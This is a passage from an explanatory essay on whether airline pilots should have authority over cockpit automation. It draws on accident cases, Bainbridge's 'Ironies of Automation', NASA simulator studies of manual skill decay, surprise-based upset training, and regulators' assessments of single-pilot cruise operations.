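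The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found manual handling errors in more than 60 percent of the accident reports it reviewed, including wrong control inputs and poor recoveries from upsets. Even if a design flaw or a fault came first in many of these accidents, the pilot's handling of the controls often contributed to them. Any estimate of how much pilots add has to include these errors as well as the rescues.

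### Which rescues people remember

The rescue stories are a biased sample too. In 1985, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all its hydraulics and most of its tail fin. Its crew also used engine thrust for control and kept the plane in the air for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. In 2003, a missile strike disabled the hydraulics of a DHL Airbus A300 leaving Baghdad, and the crew landed it using only thrust. The damage differed in each case, so these flights don't give a success rate. But people who know only about the DHL landing and United 232 will think the method is more reliable than it is.

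Researchers can introduce the same bias when they choose their cases. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, reviewed 20 incident reports and five accidents: Qantas 72, US Airways 1549, Qantas 32, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302. They concluded that experienced crews made well-reasoned, well-timed and effective decisions, and that time pressure made it harder to respond well. Both conclusions are plausible, but the study's FAA sponsors picked the five accidents as relevant examples, and it is hard to judge a decision without being influenced by how the flight ended. The crews' circumstances also differed. The Qantas 32 crew had most of an hour with the autopilot working, while the Ethiopian crew had a few minutes near the ground and a trim wheel they could not turn.

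### Comparing pilots with the right automation

These flights do not offer a fair comparison between pilots and autopilots. The DC-10's autopilot had no connection to anything that still worked, and nobody had designed the Falcon's to bank the aircraft to recover from a trim runaway. To find out what pilots add, researchers would have to give the same fault, with the same information, to a crew and to automation designed to handle it. They would also have to count the times each acted when nothing was wrong.

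For United 232, NASA's thrust-control software comes close to an automated alternative to the pilots, and it suggests that a computer can steer better. For Atlas 3591, the obvious candidate is the system that pulls fighter jets out of dives. The NTSB thinks that successfully adapting it for airliners could dramatically reduce crashes involving disoriented pilots, and recommended that the FAA convene experts to study the benefits and risks. Such a system would have to overrule a pilot who was pushing firmly on the controls.

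Yet this comparison would favour the computer, because its designers would know which fault was coming, and the argument for human control is about faults they don't know. A fairer test would keep the faults secret from both designers and crews. General-purpose automation might still do well, because many unfamiliar faults have familiar effects, such as a dropping wing or falling speed. It would probably do worst where someone has to change the goal or doubt the instruments, as the crew did on Qantas 32 and the technicians did for Lufthansa 1829.

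### Authority does not have to mean flying by hand

The evidence supports giving pilots the final say when the automation's sensors, controls or goal no longer fit the situation, but not flying by hand whenever something alarming happens. The Qantas 32 crew used their authority mainly to decide which instructions to ignore, and the autopilot gave them time to do so. On Singapore Airlines 321, the worst was over before anyone could have taken the controls.

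Pilots' authority to override the automation helps only if it extends to the part that has failed. The Falcon's pilots could push the stick as far as they liked but could not move the trim, because the computers registered the automatic trim as working. A manual trim control that always worked might have ended the event in seconds, and designers can provide one without knowing which soldered joint will fail.

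Pilots also need a safe first step when they can't tell an unforeseen fault from an ordinary surprise. At Houston, the co-pilot could have checked the attitude display before pushing the nose down, or disconnected the autopilot and held a normal pitch. Either would have taken a few seconds, and the aircraft was still about 6,000 feet up.

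## Whether pilots stay able to take over

The co-pilot at Houston had correct displays and needed only a few seconds of ordinary instrument flying, but he did not manage it. A pilot's authority to override the automation helps only as far as the pilot has the skill and attention to use it, and reliable automation gives pilots less practice in both.

A long-haul pilot who flies 620 hours a year in ten-hour flights would make 62 flights. If the pilot is the one flying on half of them, and flies by hand for six minutes each time, he or she would get about three hours of practice a year, nearly all of it with the aircraft working normally.

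### Bainbridge's argument

In her classic paper on this problem, *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest, above all to step in when something goes wrong. But operators had stayed able to step in by doing the work that was then automated. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aviation.

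The first skill pilots lose is hand-flying. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. Bainbridge describes experienced operators bringing a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault or from his own clumsy inputs.

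Pilots can also lose track of the flight. People who control a process by hand carry predictions and half-made decisions in their heads, and these take time to build up. Bainbridge notes that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot who has to act at once after an hour of watching the autopilot doesn't have that time.

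The third loss is in diagnosis, which depends on knowing how the system behaves. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they forget much of what they learn in a classroom if they don't practise it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

Asking the operator to watch more carefully does not solve this. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

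Airline flying is a milder case than the one she describes. Pilots still take off and land, they are allowed to switch off the autopilot for practice, and their procedures require them to check the computer's work as it goes along. How much skill they keep depends on whether they actually do these things.

### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used, with varying amounts of automation. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the programmed route.

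| Skill | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying | Stay within 300 feet of the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 altitudes missed by hand, with or without the flight director; 1 of 48 on autopilot |
| Hand-flying | Stay within 10 knots of the assigned speed on arrival | 11 of 48 speeds missed by hand with the flight director, 7 without; 4 on autopilot |
| Keeping track | Set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 of 16 pilots failed |
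| Keeping track | Fly the published heading after breaking off the approach | 6 of 16 failed |
| Diagnosis | Compare a faulty altimeter with the others | 5 of 16 did not |
| Diagnosis | Identify a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 did not |

The differences in hand-flying on arrival were not statistically significant. The pilots' hand-flying suffered more when they broke off the approach, a busy moment. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

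The pilots had more serious trouble with navigation. All but one could still tune a radio beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

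The hardest test was a blockage that made every airspeed reading false. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. At the first warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only 5 added thrust. Half the pilots had at most 2 stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the rest had 4 to 13.

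In some ways the experiment was harder than a real flight. Casner and colleagues had switched off the alerts for failed instruments, and the co-pilot, who was working with them, had been told not to point out problems. On an airliner, an alert or the co-pilot would probably have drawn the pilot's attention to several of these errors.

The experiment also had no comparison group and no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show that automation caused the weaknesses. The best evidence on the cause comes from asking the pilots, roughly every two minutes, what kind of thing they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when the automation was flying, and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director.

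Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The correlation may also arise only because inattentive people navigate badly, whatever automation they use. Still, it fits Bainbridge's argument that following the flight maintains the skill.

Hand-flying held up best, but all 16 pilots had learned it thoroughly before they came to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to pilots who get less of that early training. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about later generations of plant operators.

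### Emergencies that do not look like the drill

Casner, Geven and Williams found that a pilot can know a drill and still not recognise when to use it. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes their 2013 experiment, which put 18 working 747 pilots through simulated emergencies. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came as they had in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways. The release gives no error rates.

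Geven's explanation is that standard drills leave out the first step, recognising the emergency in the many forms it can take. A pilot who knows that today's session covers engine failures doesn't have to work out what the noise means. This may partly explain why a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed four months earlier did not help the pilot flying on Air France 447.

Surprise also disrupts a response that pilots have just rehearsed. In *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots practise stall recovery in predictable scenarios, then tested them on expected and unexpected stalls. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the FAA's recovery steps when the stall surprised them, even though the steps begin with disconnecting the autopilot and lowering the nose and are not hard to remember.

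These comparisons probably carry over to real flights better than the raw error counts do. Pilots in a simulator expect something to fail and know they are not in danger, so a real surprise is likely to affect them more. On the other hand, researchers choose difficult situations and sometimes remove help that a crew would normally have. In the airspeed test, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stick shaker, but this is weak evidence of how often an airline crew would get that slow. The result still makes it risky for a manufacturer to assume, as Boeing did with MCAS, that pilots will respond to a fault immediately and correctly.

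### Practising upsets and surprises

Since 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots for flight outside the normal range, which the rules call the extended envelope. According to a 2016 FAA presentation, pilots fly by hand at low speed and without reliable airspeed readings, recover from upsets and bounced landings, and experience a full stall with an instructor guiding them. The full stall is an important addition because earlier training usually stopped at the first warning. Pilots repeat the exercises in a high-grade simulator every two years, or every three for bounced landings.

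A scheduled session can easily become another predictable drill. A later Dutch experiment tested less predictable training on 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. All the pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. One group knew which failure was coming and repeated the same few runs. The other group at first knew only that something would fail, and the researchers mixed the failures and varied the timing, the side affected and the wind.

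Both groups then flew a circuit in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control. The two groups had flown equally well by hand in a separate test, so the difference probably came from how well they understood the failures. Some of the pilots in trouble added power, which made the thrust more uneven.

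The varied practice gave no clear advantage when the pilots faced a different surprise, a false airspeed reading. It seems to have taught them how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust rather than how to stay calm in general. An airline would therefore have to vary its practice across many kinds of fault. The researchers also tested the pilots soon after the training, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would last until the next session two years later.

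How pilots practise stalls also matters. Landman (2023) compared pilots who brought the aircraft into a stall themselves with pilots who started in a frozen simulator and had to recover as soon as it moved. In a later surprise stall, the first group lowered the nose less firmly and felt more time pressure. They were slightly better at recognising the signs of a stall, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. A good course probably needs both exercises, the first to teach recognition and the second to teach quick reactions.

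None of these experiments shows that the training prevents accidents, and accident figures may not show it for a long time. Even if the training cut loss-of-control accidents from two a year to one, five years of figures could easily be too few to confirm the improvement. For now, the case for varied training rests on small simulator experiments, though their results consistently favor it.

### Flying by hand on ordinary flights

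Airlines can also let pilots switch the automation off on normal flights. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flight path management encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually in suitable conditions. The guidance is advisory, so an airline can follow it cautiously.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* quotes pilots who say that many carriers discourage or even prohibit manual flying on passenger flights. Other pilots fear that the airline's flight data monitoring will show them exceeding set limits. One pilot says that less experienced colleagues practise less than experienced ones, and asks how they will ever gain the experience. These are selected comments in a trade publication, so they show obstacles to manual flying but not how common those obstacles are.

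A paper for the 2019 assembly of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, asked it to recommend ways to maintain manual flying skills and to urge member states to reduce dependence on automation. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an ICAO working group has since found that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology, leaving many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at basic hand-flying.

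That sounds worse than the results of the NASA experiment, in which hand-flying was the skill that lasted best. Both findings could be right if younger pilots never learned to hand-fly as thoroughly as the 16 pilots in the experiment. Those 16 were volunteers who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, so they weren't typical of new airline co-pilots.

What pilots practise matters as much as how often they practise. Many fly by hand while following the flight director, so the computer still works out where the aircraft should point. Casner and colleagues think this probably does too little to keep pilots good at reading the instruments. Switching the flight director off as well gives better practice but leaves pilots less attention for everything else, so it suits a quiet arrival in good weather.

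More hand-flying may also do little to help pilots diagnose problems or keep track of the flight, the skills that had faded more. Pilots can practise some of these skills with the autopilot on. A common rule of thumb allows 3 nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so an aircraft at 35,000 feet that has to reach 5,000 feet should start descending about 90 nautical miles out. A pilot who works this out before looking at the computer's answer gets some practice and checks the programming.

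Barshi recommends "proper paranoia", which means remembering that even very reliable automation may do something unexpected at any minute. This is sensible advice, but hard to follow for hours if Bainbridge is right about the limits of attention. A habit such as calculating the descent is more dependable because it gives the pilot something to do.

Training also has to leave room for judgement. Bainbridge found it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to the discipline itself. It argues that the field treats variation in how people work as a liability, although procedures and automation would rarely work without it. The crew of Qantas 32 departed from a procedure when they declined to move fuel through a damaged wing. But the co-pilot at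 Houston also departed from normal practice, so airlines still have to teach pilots when to do so.

### One pilot in the cockpit during cruise

Proposals to leave one pilot alone during cruise would make flights depend more on each pilot's skill and attention. The longest flights now carry three or four pilots, who take turns to rest while two remain at the controls. In what European regulators call extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would fly the takeoff and landing together and take turns to rest in between. On a flight with ten hours of cruise, each would spend about five hours watching the automation alone, whereas Bainbridge put the limit for effective watching at half an hour.

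A second pilot can notice what the first has missed and share the work, but is not a perfect safeguard. The captain at Houston did not stop the dive, and the captain of the Falcon 7X at first worked against the manoeuvre that was saving the aircraft. On Lufthansa 1829, however, one pilot had to hold the stick back by hand for most of an hour while the other exchanged messages with the technicians. On the redesigned 737 MAX, the checklist lets both pilots turn a stiff trim wheel together.

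The second pilot also covers for illness. Aviation doctors often use a "1 percent rule", which lets a pilot fly in a crew of two if the chance of sudden incapacity over the next year is below 1 percent. A year has 8,760 hours, so this allows one incapacitation in about 880,000 hours. The target in certification rules is generally no more than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. The medical limit allows a rate more than 1,000 times higher, and a healthy second pilot makes up much of the difference. If that pilot is asleep, the automation has to keep the aircraft safe until he or she can take over.

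In quiet conditions, the autopilot may be able to keep an aircraft stable without a pilot. On 17 February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The autopilot kept the aircraft stable for about ten minutes with no pilot in control, and nothing else went wrong in that time. The captain could not get in with the normal door code and used the emergency code, but the ill co-pilot opened the door before it took effect. The captain then diverted to Madrid. Supporters of reduced crews can point out that the autopilot coped in these conditions, and that airlines already accept short periods with one pilot in the cockpit.

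Pilots may have little time to respond after a fault. On Air France 447, the captain got back to the cockpit about 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled. Two pilots had been at the controls throughout, so having a second pilot did not prevent the accident. But a lone pilot would have had nobody to point out the climb, and sleep inertia may slow a colleague's thinking for several minutes after waking from deep sleep.

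In 2025, EASA published the results of a study it had commissioned on cruising with one pilot at the controls. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as today's operations with two. Its concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, toilet breaks and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. It left open whether cruising with one pilot could be shown to be as safe in a different cockpit.

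Airbus has explored such a cockpit for the A350 and argues that new technology has made flying safer for decades. It has also tested automatic emergency diversions and landings, similar to Garmin's Autoland but on a larger scale. Dassault designed the cockpit of its Falcon 10X business jet to let one pilot rest during cruise.

Better automation can address the concern about incapacitation more easily than the one about cross-checking. An aircraft that detects an unresponsive pilot and lands itself would deal with an illness, but it would not necessarily help a conscious pilot who has misread the situation or whose aircraft has false sensor data. After the study, EASA turned to "smart cockpit" technology that could also support crews of two. Introducing it with two pilots aboard first seems better, since airlines could then measure how often the equipment catches errors while a second pilot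 is still there to catch the rest.
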